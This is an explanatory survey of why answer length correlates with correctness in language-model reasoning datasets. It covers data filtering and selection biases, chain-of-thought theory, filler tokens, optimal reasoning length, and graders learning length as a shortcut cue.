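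Responses that state an answer without any working are short and usually wrong, so including them in a dataset makes length correlate with correctness. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 worked solutions to four-option questions, all 2,000 tokens long, and 700 of them are right. It also contains 200 bare guesses of ten tokens each, 50 of which are right by luck. Length can't predict which worked solutions are right, but across the whole dataset right responses average 1,867 tokens and wrong ones 1,337. On problems without answer options, lucky guesses are rarer, so the gap is wider.

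This cause is only partly incidental, because a guess is often wrong for lack of reasoning. But its short length doesn't make it wrong, since padding it to 2,000 tokens would leave it just as likely to be wrong.

Dataset compilers can remove many bare guesses with a simple format check. Tian and colleagues and *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation* both require each response to contain a reasoning part and a final answer. The check wouldn't catch a response whose reasoning part is a single empty sentence. Tian and colleagues don't report how many responses it removed.

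### Filters that favour one length

A filter links length to correctness whenever it removes more wrong solutions of one length than of another. *Competency Problems* (2021) worked out the general case, starting from a feature that has no connection with the label. Take the feature to be "longer than 5,000 tokens", and suppose that exactly half of the long solutions are right. If a filter removes a fraction r of the long wrong solutions and nothing else, the share of right solutions among the remaining long ones is

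$$\frac{0.5}{0.5 + 0.5(1 - r)} = \frac{1}{2 - r}.$$

If half of the long solutions are correct, removing half of the wrong ones raises the correct share to 67%, and removing nine-tenths of them raises it to 91%. Collecting more solutions in the same way makes the estimate of this share more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

Filtering out repetitive responses is probably one incidental cause of the link between length and correctness. *Distribution-Aligned Sequence Distillation* discards responses that repeat the same content, which is sensible because a model stuck in a loop produces poor training material. These responses are often very long and rarely reach a right answer, so the long solutions that remain are correct more often than the teacher's long solutions usually are.

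Data selection can even reverse an existing preference for longer responses. *High-Value Training Data from Noisy, Diverse Sources* (2026) examined pairs of responses in which one was marked as preferred. The preferred response had fewer characters in 40.3% of the pairs. The study then applied three methods that estimate how useful each pair is for training and kept the top 10%. Under TracIn, which has no explicit rule about length, the share with a shorter preferred response rose to 80.6%. It rose to 57.2% under influence functions and 45.3% under TRAK. When the study kept 90% of the pairs, all three shares were within two percentage points of the original. A preferred response isn't necessarily correct, and the study didn't test whether the trained models relied on length.

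### When only right solutions remain

Many compilers keep only solutions that pass an answer check. Every solution in such a set has the same label, so length cannot correlate with correctness, and a model can't learn from the set alone whether long solutions are more often right or wrong. The distribution of lengths is still skewed. In the two-teacher example, the wordy teacher wrote half of all solutions but 75% of those that passed the check (900 of 1,200). A student trained on them sees mostly long solutions and can't tell from the data that the strong teacher's longest ones were wrong.

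Filtering can also shorten a dataset. Besides removing hard problems, it tends to remove the longer attempts at each problem, since those are more often wrong. Tian and colleagues avoided much of the loss of hard problems by resampling each teacher until a solution passed the check. Resampling doesn't prevent the loss of longer attempts, because each problem still contributes only a successful attempt.

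A dataset known as verified may still contain wrong solutions. OpenR1-Math-220k keeps problems with at least one right solution, and some of those problems also have wrong ones. *OpenR1-GNT-69k* collects 69,322 solutions from it that the answer check marked wrong. Combining datasets can also bring the correlation back. OpenThoughts2-1M, an earlier dataset from Guha and colleagues' project, includes 600,000 checked solutions from OpenR1 and 200,000 unchecked ones from other sources. If the unchecked solutions are usually shorter or longer than the checked ones, length predicts correctness in the combined set.

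### Longer steps in selected solutions

Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *On the Step Length Confounding in LLM Reasoning Data Selection*, found that a common way of choosing among correct solutions favors length. A developer with several solutions to each problem may want the ones that best suit the student model. One approach is to average the logarithms of the probabilities the student assigns to each token, given the text before it. The logarithm is zero for a token with probability 1 and more negative for less probable tokens, so a higher average means the text is more natural to the student.

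The study used 800 mathematics problems from a dataset called LIMO-v2. Four teachers (QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and gpt-oss-120b) each supplied five solutions per problem, for a total of 20 per problem and 16,000 overall. Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model, scored them, and four selection rules each kept five of every 20:

- the highest average log probability
- the lowest perplexity
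- the lowest entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about each next token
- the highest Local LP, which scores each step using only the question and the four previous steps as context

Perplexity is calculated directly from the average log probability, so the first two rules should pick the same solutions, and the study effectively compares three rules.

Under every rule, the selected solutions had longer steps than the rejected ones, whose steps averaged about 30 tokens. A step is roughly a sentence. The difference remained when Wang and colleagues split the solutions into steps at blank lines or with a standard language-processing tool.

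They attribute this to the first token of each step. Words such as "But" or "Wait" open a step and decide where the reasoning goes next, so they are hard to predict, while the words that follow are easier. Let Z be the share of a solution's tokens that begin a step. The average log probability is then

$$s = Z\, s_{\text{first}} + (1 - Z)\, s_{\text{rest}},$$

where $s_{\text{first}}$ and $s_{\text{rest}}$ are the averages for the first tokens and for all the others. Suppose that first tokens have a log probability of −6 and the others −0.3. In a solution with ten-token steps, Z is 0.1 and the average is (−6 − 9 × 0.3)/10 = −0.87. With 60-token steps, it is (−6 − 59 × 0.3)/60, or about −0.40. Two solutions of 6,000 tokens each, one in 600 short steps and the other in 100 long ones, would get these different scores even though the student finds their first tokens equally surprising and their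 other tokens equally easy. The long steps simply dilute the improbable tokens.

Dilution may not be the whole explanation. In one pair of example steps from the paper, an eight-token step averages −2.15 and a 67-token step averages −0.41. Without their first tokens, the averages are about −1.51 and −0.33, so roughly two-thirds of the gap remains. Two steps chosen as illustrations can't establish a pattern, but they suggest that long steps may also be easier to predict after the first token.

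Total length showed the opposite pattern. Selected solutions averaged about 9,800 tokens and rejected ones about 15,400. Within each teacher's solutions, however, scores rose with total length, which is an example of Simpson's paradox. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote longer steps than the other teachers, and its lowest average score at any length was higher than any other teacher's highest. The rules therefore drew heavily on that one teacher.

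Wang and colleagues propose two corrections. *ASLEC-DROP* leaves the first token of every step out of the average, which would give both invented solutions a score of −0.3. *ASLEC-CASL* keeps these tokens but estimates the effect of their share with a linear regression,

$$s = \beta_1 s_{\text{first}} + \beta_2 s_{\text{rest}} + \gamma Z + \varepsilon,$$

where ε is the part that the regression leaves unexplained, and then uses s − γZ as the score. Over all the solutions, γ was −0.680. A solution in which the share of first tokens is higher by 0.05 therefore scores lower by 0.034, which is equivalent to making every token about 3% less probable.

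The estimate was negative for each of the four teachers, so differences between teachers aren't the only cause. Its size is less certain. When Wang and colleagues added total length to the regression, γ shrank from −0.529 to −0.043 for Qwen3-32B's solutions but only from −1.284 to −1.166 for gpt-oss-120b's.

To test the corrections, they trained four students on the solutions selected from LIMO-v2 and a second dataset, AceReason-1.1-SFT. They report average gains of 6.28% for ASLEC-DROP and 9.08% for ASLEC-CASL over Local LP, the stronger of two existing rules in these tests. Averaging the differences in the paper's results over both datasets and all four students confirms that these gains are in percentage points. Local LP averaged 46.3, so the relative gains are about 14% and 20%. However, the averages printed for AceReason-1.1-SFT don't match the individual scores beside them. Recalculating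 those averages raises the gains to about 7.8 and 10.7 points.

Part of the gain comes from undoing harm that the older rules did. After training on LIMO-v2 solutions, Qwen3-4B-Base got these scores on MATH-500:

| How the solutions were selected | MATH-500 score |
|---|---|
| Highest average log probability | 59.4% |
| Highest Local LP | 71.6% |
| At random | 73.2% |
| ASLEC-DROP | 77.8% |
| ASLEC-CASL | 80.0% |

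Random selection did better than both older rules, so for this student, ASLEC-CASL's 6.8-point gain over random selection is a fairer measure of what the correction adds.

Nearly all of the solutions in this study had passed an answer check, except for some that Wang and colleagues added for the hardest LIMO-v2 problems, which came close to the right answer. The bias therefore links step length to selection rather than correctness. Applying the same rules to unchecked solutions from teachers of unequal accuracy would change the mix of teachers, and with it the correlation between length and correctness.

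### Missing statistics

To estimate how much of a dataset's correlation is incidental, a researcher needs response lengths broken down by both teacher and correctness, but few such figures exist. *Learning to Reason*, *Compress-Distill* and Tian and colleagues give lengths by teacher, but only for solutions that passed a check. *ShorterBetter* compares the lengths of right and wrong answers, but the answers come from an experiment rather than a training set. Hugging Face's announcement of OpenR1-Math-220k gives neither breakdown.

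The solutions are public, though. Hugging Face released its unfiltered set, and Wang and colleagues released every solution they sampled, including the wrong ones. They report at least 25 correct solutions and up to 75 wrong ones from the four teachers for each LIMO-v2 problem, which is enough to calculate the missing figures for that dataset.

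## Does extra length itself make answers more accurate?

When researchers make a model write more on the same problem, accuracy usually rises at first and then levels off or falls. The best length tends to be greater for harder problems and smaller for more capable models. Even if a dataset compiler removed all the incidental causes of the link between length and correctness, the effect of length on accuracy would remain, because writing more can change the answer a model reaches.

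### Why written steps can help

Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, networks that pass each token through a fixed number of layers. A model with 40 layers does 40 rounds of processing before it writes its next token, however hard the question is. Writing down an intermediate result gets around this limit, because the model can read the result back and start again from the first layer. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that reasoning models use about as many layers as the base models they came from, so the reasoning models' gains seem to come from writing longer text rather than from using more layers per token.

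If someone rearranges five numbered cups 100 times, a model that has to give the final order immediately must combine all 100 rearrangements within its layers. If the model instead writes the new order after each rearrangement, each step depends only on the previous order and the next rearrangement.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much a transformer gains from such steps. For an input of n tokens, their results are:

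| Steps before the answer | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰, a class of highly parallel problems |
| Proportional to log n | At most the problems a computer can solve with working memory proportional to log n |
| Proportional to n | Everything a finite-state machine can compute, including the cup problem |
| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems a computer can solve in polynomial time |

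The last two rows follow from a more general result. Let CoT(t) be the problems a transformer can solve with t steps, and TIME(t) those that a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can solve in time proportional to t. Then

$$\mathrm{TIME}(t) \subseteq \mathrm{CoT}(t) \subseteq \widetilde{\mathrm{TIME}}(t^2 + n^2),$$

where the tilde means that logarithmic factors are ignored. In other words, t written steps are enough to imitate t steps of a computer, and a computer can imitate them in turn in roughly t² + n² steps.

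These results require the transformer's numerical precision to grow with the logarithm of the total text length. The left-hand inclusion also assumes idealised attention, which gives equal weight to every token it selects, and small changes to the standard design. The claim that a transformer without steps can't solve the cup problem depends on a widely believed but unproven conjecture. Most importantly, the results describe what a transformer could compute with ideal weights, and they don't show that training finds those weights.

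In *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought*, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran (2026) proved under similar assumptions that a large enough increase in the number of steps always makes more problems solvable. For any reasonable budget of r(n) steps, with r(n) at least n, some problems can't be solved within that budget but can be solved with r(n)^1.01 steps. A given school mathematics problem needn't be one of them.

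### Tokens without content

If the benefit came only from extra processing, a model could write anything before its answer and gain just as much. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, tested this with rows of dots. They trained small four-layer models on a task called 3SUM, in which the model sees a list of short digit sequences and decides whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. With 12 sequences of three digits each, models that answered immediately were right 66% of the time, which is close to chance. Models with dots before the answer were right 100% of the time, even though they had one-fifth as many passes through the training data.

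On a second task, matching pairs, the best accuracy was 78.7% with no intermediate tokens, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with a worked solution. So extra tokens can improve accuracy even when they carry no information about the reasoning.

The benefit is narrow, though. Each dot gives the model another place to do a calculation, such as adding one pair of inputs, and a later layer can check all the sums at once. But the dots are the same whatever the model has calculated, so they can't carry a result back to the first layer. A transformer with a polynomial number of dots is still limited to TC⁰, so dots would not be enough for the cup problem, assuming the same conjecture.

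Pfau and colleagues also found that models don't easily learn to use dots. Their successful 3SUM models trained on a mixture of dots and worked solutions that listed the pair sums in a fixed order. Models trained on dots alone did no better than models given no dots. Training on worked solutions in which each step depended on the last result didn't help either, and most solutions to ordinary mathematics problems have this structure. In earlier tests that Pfau and colleagues cite, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 gained nothing from filler on common question-answering and mathematics benchmarks. Both models are several generations old, so these results are weak evidence about current ones.

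### Experiments that change the length

*The Impact of Reasoning Step Length on Large Language Models* (Jin et al., 2024), one of the first studies of this question, varied the length of the worked examples in a prompt. A summary of this research on the software company Kore.ai's blog, *When using Chain of Thought, what is the optimal number of steps*, reports that longer steps improved reasoning even when they added no new information, and that keeping the examples long enough mattered more than keeping them correct. But longer examples also change the solutions a model writes, possibly adding real steps, so these experiments don't separate the effect of length from that of content.

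*How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) tested models with prompts for different writing styles, such as bullet points, numbers only or Chinese. Accuracy depended mainly on how many tokens the model wrote and much less on the style. Individual questions seemed to require a minimum number of tokens. On one question, prompts led to the right answer if the response exceeded a certain length and to a wrong answer if it didn't, with two exceptions. The pattern held only for reasonably informative solutions and was less clear for weaker models on harder problems.

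Skipping reasoning lowers accuracy much more on some tasks than on others. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, forced models that reason about images to answer immediately. The accuracy of one model, R1-VL, fell from 52.8% to 26.2% on MathVerse, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams, but only from 80.3% to 79.6% on AI2D, a set of questions about science diagrams.

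Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Does Thinking More always Help?*, did the reverse and pushed models past the point where they would normally stop. Whenever a model tried to end its reasoning, the researchers blocked the marker that closes it, added the word "Wait" and let the model continue. The results for the smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, were:

| Dataset | Mean reasoning tokens | Right answers |
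|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, normal stop | 385 | 82.2% |
| GSM8K, extended | 1,100 | 87.3% |
| GSM8K, extended further | 15,980 | 70.3% |
| MATH-500, normal stop | 2,657 | 83.2% |
| MATH-500, extended | 4,983 | about 84.7% |
| MATH-500, extended further | 16,109 | 78.3% |

Two larger models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, showed the same rise and fall. The method may exaggerate the fall, because "Wait" suggests a mistake in the reasoning so far and may lead a model to abandon a right answer.

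Caldarella and colleagues found that even without such prompting, models often reach the right answer and then end with a wrong one. They cut finished solutions after every line and had the model answer from each partial solution. If each model had stopped at its first right answer, average accuracy would have been almost 10 percentage points higher.

That figure is an upper limit, because nobody can find the right stopping point without knowing the answer. Repeated chances to guess also raise it. A model that guessed at random among four options at each of ten cuts would be right at least once 94% of the time. But luck doesn't seem to be the main cause, since models lost a right answer on 24% of questions without options and only 11% of multiple-choice questions, where lucky guesses are more likely.

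### Why does accuracy fall again?

Ghosal and colleagues attribute both the rise and the fall to randomness. In their simplified model, a model's answers are numbers spread around a typical answer, and the reward is highest at the right answer and declines smoothly on both sides. Let d be the distance between the typical answer and the right one, and let S be the variance of the answers plus the variance of the reward curve. The expected reward is

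$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi S}}\exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2S}\right),$$

which is highest when S = d². If the typical answer is far from the right one, some extra spread reaches the right answer more often, and any further spread dilutes the answers. Ghosal and colleagues conclude that most of the early gain is an illusion, since the reasoning doesn't improve. In support, they measured the entropy of the 1.5-billion-parameter model's final answers, a measure of how scattered they are. On GSM8K it rose from 0.23 to 2.79 as reasoning grew from 385 to 6,136 tokens.

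This explains the fall better than the rise. The formula gives closer answers more credit, but checking the answer to a mathematics problem gives no credit for 74 when the answer is 75. Random changes to a wrong answer would rarely produce the right one, so randomness alone is unlikely to explain a gain of five points.

Nohara, Nakamura and Yokota (2026), in *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models*, tested whether the typical answer improves too. They used reinforcement learning to train many versions of three small models, varying mainly how strongly training discouraged long answers. On AIME 2024, the best length-penalised version of Qwen3-4B-Base got 24.7% right with about 6,600 tokens per answer, while the version without a penalty got 19.5% with over 12,000. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so this gap is about one and a half right answers. But accuracy also peaked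 at a middle length in many of their other tests, including some on programming tasks. For one of the three models, they repeated the tests with the token limit raised from 32,000 to 64,000 and found the same pattern, so truncation doesn't explain it.

They then compared ordinary accuracy with the share of problems on which a model's most common answer was right. This second measure kept rising with length even where ordinary accuracy had levelled off or fallen. The two can move apart in this way:

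| Answers to one problem | Shorter solutions | Longer solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 35% | 30% |
| Most common wrong answer | 40% | 20% |
| Other wrong answers | 25% | 50% |

In this invented case, longer solutions make a single answer less likely to be right but change the majority vote from wrong to right. The extra length improves the typical answer but makes individual answers vary more, and accuracy depends on which effect is larger. This fits another result from Ghosal and colleagues, in which using 16,000 tokens for one extended solution lowered GSM8K accuracy by about 12 points, while using them for several separate solutions and taking a vote raised it by about 10.

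Each version had different training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length. Accuracy also didn't always fall. On AIME 2025, the hardest of the four mathematics benchmarks, two of the three models kept improving up to the longest solutions, and Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 13.3% to 21.5%. Nohara and colleagues suggest that these solutions were still too short for accuracy to peak.

### A model of the best length

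Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When More is Less*, explain the peak by a trade-off. Splitting a problem into more steps makes each step easier, but every step is another chance to make a mistake. They tested this on long additions, where they could set the number of steps exactly. To add seven numbers, for example, a solution can do one addition in each of six steps or three additions in each of two. They trained small GPT-2 models on solutions of various lengths and used a special token to tell them how many additions to do per step. For problems with 24 additions, the accuracies were:

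| Steps | Right answers |
|---|---|
| 5 | 96% |
| 6 | 95% |
| 8 | 94% |
| 12 | 89% |
| 24 | 68% |

This test isolates the effect of length better than the others because the arithmetic is the same at every length. Across a wider range of lengths, accuracy rose and then fell as length increased.

Their mathematical model has three quantities: T, the number of additions in the problem; M, the ability of the model, roughly how many additions it can manage in one step; and C, the hardest problem that training prepares it for. In a solution with N steps, the model sets up a step wrongly with probability T/C and calculates it wrongly with probability T/(NM). If every step must succeed, the accuracy is

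$$A(N) = \alpha\left[\left(1 - \frac{T}{C}\right)\left(1 - \frac{T}{NM}\right)\right]^N,$$

where α is a constant. The best number of steps is

$$N^* = \frac{TZ}{M(Z+1)}, \qquad Z = W_{-1}\left(-\frac{1 - T/C}{e}\right),$$

where $W_{-1}$ is the lower branch of the Lambert W function, which solves $we^w = x$ for w.

The following three cases use α = 1 and C = 2,000. In the first case, a model with ability M = 40 solves a problem with 20 additions. It sets up 1% of steps wrongly and, when it uses four steps, miscalculates 12.5% of them. Its accuracy with four steps is therefore (0.99 × 0.875)⁴, or about 56%. The second case halves the model's ability, and the third doubles the number of additions.

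| Steps | T = 20, M = 40 | T = 20, M = 20 | T = 40, M = 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.5% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 55.1% | 24.5% | 24.0% |
| 4 | 56.3% | 30.4% | 29.2% |
| 8 | 55.1% | 31.7% | 29.2% |
| 20 | 49.3% | 29.3% | 23.9% |
| Best length, N* | 3.9 | 7.7 | 5.7 |

Halving the model's ability doubles the best length, and doubling the problem's difficulty raises it by almost half. If each solution has the best whole number of steps, accuracy is 56% with four steps, 30% with six and 32% with eight. If these solutions are pooled, the longer ones are wrong more often, even though none is longer than it should be.

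The formula describes the curve's shape better than its height. With α = 1, accuracy cannot exceed $e^{-T/M}$, which is 61% in the first case and 37% in the other two, because these error rates make splitting a problem only slightly useful. Wu and colleagues extend the analysis to other error rates. The GPT-2 results also don't quite match the explanation. If all steps in a solution are equally reliable, 96% accuracy over five steps implies an error rate of about 0.8% per step, while 68% over 24 steps implies about 1.6%. The smallest steps were less reliable than the largest, so long solutions may have another disadvantage, such as more text for the model to keep track of. The formula also treats every mistake as final, whereas reasoning models sometimes go back and correct their mistakes.

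Larger language models follow the predicted trends. Wu and colleagues sampled 60 solutions of varied length to each of 30 hard MATH problems. The most accurate length fell from 14 steps for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters to four steps for one with 72 billion. *Why Does Reasoning Length Converge?* (2025) found that the best length for small Qwen2.5 models is longer on the harder levels of MATH than on GSM8K. *Critical Thinking* (2025) found a length at which accuracy peaks across a variety of reasoning tasks. A separate theory in *How does Chain of Thought decompose complex tasks?* (2026) also predicts that more capable models need shorter solutions, though its tests on the hardest AIME problems showed no clear best length.

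### Needed computation or a sign of difficulty?

A long solution may be long because the problem needs many steps or because the model is struggling. The experiments support the first explanation for short solutions, since making models skip or shorten their reasoning often lowers accuracy. The second explanation fits much of the pattern among long solutions. A model's longest answers to a question are often its worst, as the within-problem comparisons showed, and *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025) puts them 5.4 to 18.8 points below randomly chosen ones. But these results come from choosing among answers, not from changing their length. If a model wrote a long answer because its first two attempts failed, making it stop earlier would leave it with a failed attempt.

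Caldarella and colleagues' tests of early stopping support the same conclusion. Methods that end the reasoning sooner removed up to half of the unnecessary text, but they didn't stop models from losing right answers. However, extra length can also lower accuracy itself. When Wu and colleagues split additions into too many steps, accuracy fell even though the additions were no harder than the others.

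No experiment so far has divided the correlation in a real training set into these parts. Existing experiments do suggest what a model should learn from the correlation, which differs between models that write solutions and models that score them.

A model that writes solutions should learn to write out the steps it can't reliably do all at once. The number of steps it needs to write depends on the problem and on its ability, so a general preference for long or short solutions is a poor substitute for learning which steps to write out.

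A model that scores solutions receives them after the answer has been written, so adding words can't change whether that answer is correct. It should give a lower score when a necessary step is missing or wrong, and it should ignore padding. Length can still indicate how difficult the author found the problem, but only while the authors and the problems stay the same.

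## Why would a learner prefer length to the reasoning itself?

Learners tend to first pick up the features that predict a solution's label with the least computation. Measuring length takes almost none, while checking a derivation takes a separate calculation for every step. A grader can therefore start using length long before it can check the mathematics, and once it uses length, learning to check improves its predictions by less than it otherwise would.

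### Length is easy to compute

A transformer's basic operations ignore the order of the tokens, so most designs supply position information separately. Some add a different vector to the tokens at each position, and others adjust how strongly two tokens interact according to the distance between them. The position of a solution's last token equals the combined length of the problem and solution.

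Language models can learn the positions of tokens without being given position information. In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained such models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. They then trained a *probe*, a small separate network, to predict each token's position from the largest model's internal state. The probe could do this within four layers, and by the middle layer it did about as well as on a model that had received position information.

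Haviv and colleagues suggest that these models infer a token's position by counting the tokens before it, which are the only ones it can draw on. In support of this, a model whose tokens could draw on text in both directions failed to train without position information. The probe's estimates of position became less exact further into the text, but a rule such as "longer than 3,000 tokens" needs only a rough count.

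A language model stops writing by predicting an end-of-text token. *The EOS Decision and Length Extrapolation* (2020) argues that having to predict this token makes a model's internal states track length. Probes of recent models are consistent with this. A grader needs only the length of the text so far, and *LARFT* (2026) reports that this is readable in the early layers, while the length a model is about to write becomes readable only around layer 10.

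The planned length also matters for a model that writes solutions. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) predicted it with a linear probe, a weighted sum of the model's internal values. Before Llama-3.1-8B had written anything, the probe predicted the length of its GSM8K answers with an average error of 42 tokens, compared with 59 for always guessing the median. In a smaller model, the estimate of the remaining length rose by about 73 tokens at the word "Wait", though the probe may have been responding only to the word.

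Merzouk and colleagues could also lengthen or shorten Llama's answers by shifting its internal state along the direction the probe found. This suggests that training could make a small adjustment that changes how much a model writes without changing how it solves problems.

### Checking is hard to learn

The probing results show that length is easy to read, but the argument that checking is hard rests on what checking involves. A grader has to identify what each step claims, recalculate it, compare it with earlier results and notice one wrong digit among thousands of tokens. Small error rates also compound across steps, so a grader that wrongly rejects 3% of sound steps will accept a sound 20-step solution only about 54% of the time ($0.97^{20}$).

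Labels for whole solutions give a grader little help in learning to check reasoning, because they mark a solution as right or wrong without locating the mistake. A half-learned check, such as one that works for addition but not division, misses many mistakes and lowers the training error only slightly. A rough estimate of length, however, is nearly as useful as an exact one.

The size of this difference depends on the starting model. A strong language model can already do a lot of arithmetic before grader training, so it may only need to learn when to apply that ability.

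### A calculation with two cues

Suppose a collection contains equal numbers of right and wrong solutions. 80% of the right ones are long and 80% of the wrong ones are short, perhaps because of who wrote them, as in the two-teacher example. The grader also has a content check, which passes or fails each solution and agrees with the label with probability p. Assume length and the check err independently, so the check is equally likely to be wrong whether or not length is misleading.

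Let L be +1 for a long solution and −1 for a short one, and let C be +1 for a pass and −1 for a fail. Bayes' rule then gives the logarithm of the odds that a solution is right:

$$\ln\frac{P(\text{right})}{P(\text{wrong})} = L\,\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2} + C\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The weight of length is ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The weight of the content check depends on how good the check has become:

| Reliability of the check | Weight of the check | Solutions on which the cues conflict | Conflicts in which length is right | Accuracy of the grader |
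|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.41 | 44% | 73% | 80% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 38% | 63% | 80% |
| 80% | 1.39 | 32% | 50% | 80% |
| 95% | 2.94 | 23% | 17% | 95% |

Early in training, when the check is only 60% reliable, a long solution that fails it scores 1.39 − 0.41 = 0.98, which corresponds to a 73% chance of being right. That estimate is correct for this collection. Ignoring length would make the grader less accurate, because it would have to rely only on the unreliable check. Once the check is 95% reliable, the same solution scores 1.39 − 2.94, or about −1.56, and its estimated chance of being right drops to 17%.

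The grader's accuracy stays at 80% while the check improves from 60% to 80%, because the grader follows length whenever the two disagree, until the check is as reliable as length. A developer who looks only at accuracy on similar data would see no progress over that range, even though the training loss falls.

Length also affects a grader's estimate of correctness even when the check is reliable enough to override length where the two disagree. With a 95% reliable check, a long solution that passes has an estimated 98.7% chance of being right, compared with 82.6% for a short one that passes. If a developer uses this grader to choose among answers that all pass, the long ones will rank higher.

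### Less left for the content check to learn

The content check may never become reliable enough to outweigh length, because using length weakens the training signal for everything else. Graders usually train on *cross-entropy*, an error measure that is high when the model gives the true label a low probability. Under this measure, each example changes the model in proportion to the probability it still gives the wrong label. An untrained grader gives the wrong label a probability of 0.5 for every solution.

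A grader that has learned only length gives the wrong label a probability of 0.2 when length points the right way, which is 80% of the time, and 0.8 otherwise. The average is now

$$0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.2 \times 0.8 = 0.32.$$

The signal for improving the check has therefore fallen by 36%. A cue that is right with probability q leaves an average signal of 2q(1 − q), which is 0.18 for a 90% reliable cue and about 0.02 for a 99% reliable one. So length would have to predict correctness almost perfectly to remove nearly all of the signal. A length cue that is 80% reliable slows learning of the check but doesn't stop it.

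Length is misleading for a fifth of the solutions, the short correct ones and the long incorrect ones, and these provide half of the remaining signal. The parts of the network that carry out the check receive a signal proportional to the check's current weight, which is another reason a poor check improves slowly.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) named this effect *gradient starvation*, after the gradient, the signal that tells a training procedure how to change each weight. Pezeshki and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, gave it a formal definition. Let $s_i$ be the strength of feature i in the training data and $z_j^*$ the trained network's response to feature j. Feature i starves feature j if

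$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0,$$

so that making one feature stronger weakens the response to the other. They proved that this happens when two features differ in strength and the learning of one affects the learning of the other. The proof covers two features and two classes, in networks so wide that their output changes almost linearly with their weights. Language models don't meet these conditions, so the theorem makes starvation plausible for length but doesn't predict how large it would be.

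In one of their experiments on ordinary image networks, Pezeshki and colleagues trained a network to tell the handwritten digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. The images were red or green, and colour matched the label 80% or 90% of the time in training but only 10% in testing. The network scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% in testing, while a network trained on grey images scored 73.0% in testing.

However, that result can be explained without starvation. A quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong, so a learner that read every digit perfectly would match the label only 75% of the time. The two-cue calculation gives the digit a weight of 1.10 and colour a weight of at least 1.39, so a learner that had mastered both cues would still follow colour whenever they conflicted.

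Pezeshki and colleagues' experiment on photographs of faces is better evidence. The task was to tell blond hair from dark, and blond men made up only 0.85% of the training set. Hair colour defines the label, so a network that reads it well gains nothing from also using sex. Yet with ordinary training, the network was right on 94.6% of photographs overall and only 40.4% of those in the worst group, blond men. When they changed the training to limit how confident the network could become, accuracy on that group rose to 83.2%. The photographs therefore contained information about hair colour that ordinary training had not fully used.

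They compare relying on length to learning chess from a book in which a red arrow marks the best move in every position. Following the arrows gives perfect answers on the book's games, so a network that has learned to follow them has no error left from which to learn chess. Length is a much less reliable guide to correctness in a collection of worked solutions, so a network that relies on it always has some error left to learn from.

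### Can an easy cue win against a better one?

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, studied *simplicity bias*, the tendency of standard training to find simple rules. They built artificial data in which each example is a list of numbers, and measured a feature's simplicity by how few straight pieces a boundary needs to separate the two classes.

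In one dataset that Shah and colleagues tested, each example was a list of numbers. A single cut-off on the first number classified 95% of examples correctly. Any of the other numbers could classify every example correctly, but this took six cut-offs because the classes alternated in seven bands. Small networks trained without the first number learned to use the other numbers and reached 100% accuracy. Networks trained with it scored about 95%, and their accuracy fell to 50% when the researchers shuffled the first number among the test examples, so they had learned nothing usable from the other numbers.

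The two-cue calculation gives unlimited weight to a perfectly reliable feature, so this preference cannot come from weighing the evidence correctly. The networks relied on an easy cue and never learned a better one, although they were able to.

The same thing happened with images. Shah and colleagues joined a picture of a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck, so that both the digit and the vehicle indicated the class. Four standard image networks relied only on the digit. One of them, when trained on the photographs alone, told the vehicles apart 95.4% of the time.

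By this measure of simplicity, "longer than 3,000 tokens" needs one cut-off, and a rule that favours middling lengths needs only two. Checking a derivation has no description that simple, so length is at least the kind of feature that these networks preferred. But the networks were trained from scratch on data designed to make features compete. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) notes that earlier studies used such semi-synthetic data because features had no general definition. The easy cue was also right at least 95% of the time, which leaves far less error to learn from than a cue that is right 80% of the time.

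### Misleading cues in language model training

Experimenters have also planted misleading cues in the training data of language models, though not length. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) did this with three Llama models of 3 to 70 billion parameters, comparing supervised fine-tuning with two methods that also use rejected answers. *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO) trains on pairs of answers, making the preferred one more probable relative to the rejected one. *Kahneman-Tversky Optimization* (KTO) needs only a good or bad label for each answer.

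The mathematics problems came from GSM8K. In one dataset, the right solutions contained "the", "number" or "in" and the rejected ones didn't. In the other, every right answer was between 1 and 5. The cue was present in either 10% or 90% of the training examples, and the tests used a wider range of problems. Average accuracy over the three models was:

| Cue and training method | Cue in 10% of examples | Cue in 90% of examples |
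|---|---|---|
| Common words, supervised fine-tuning | 55.1% | 56.7% |
| Common words, DPO | 77.5% | 78.1% |
| Common words, KTO | 80.2% | 80.7% |
| Answers from 1 to 5, supervised fine-tuning | 53.8% | 64.3% |
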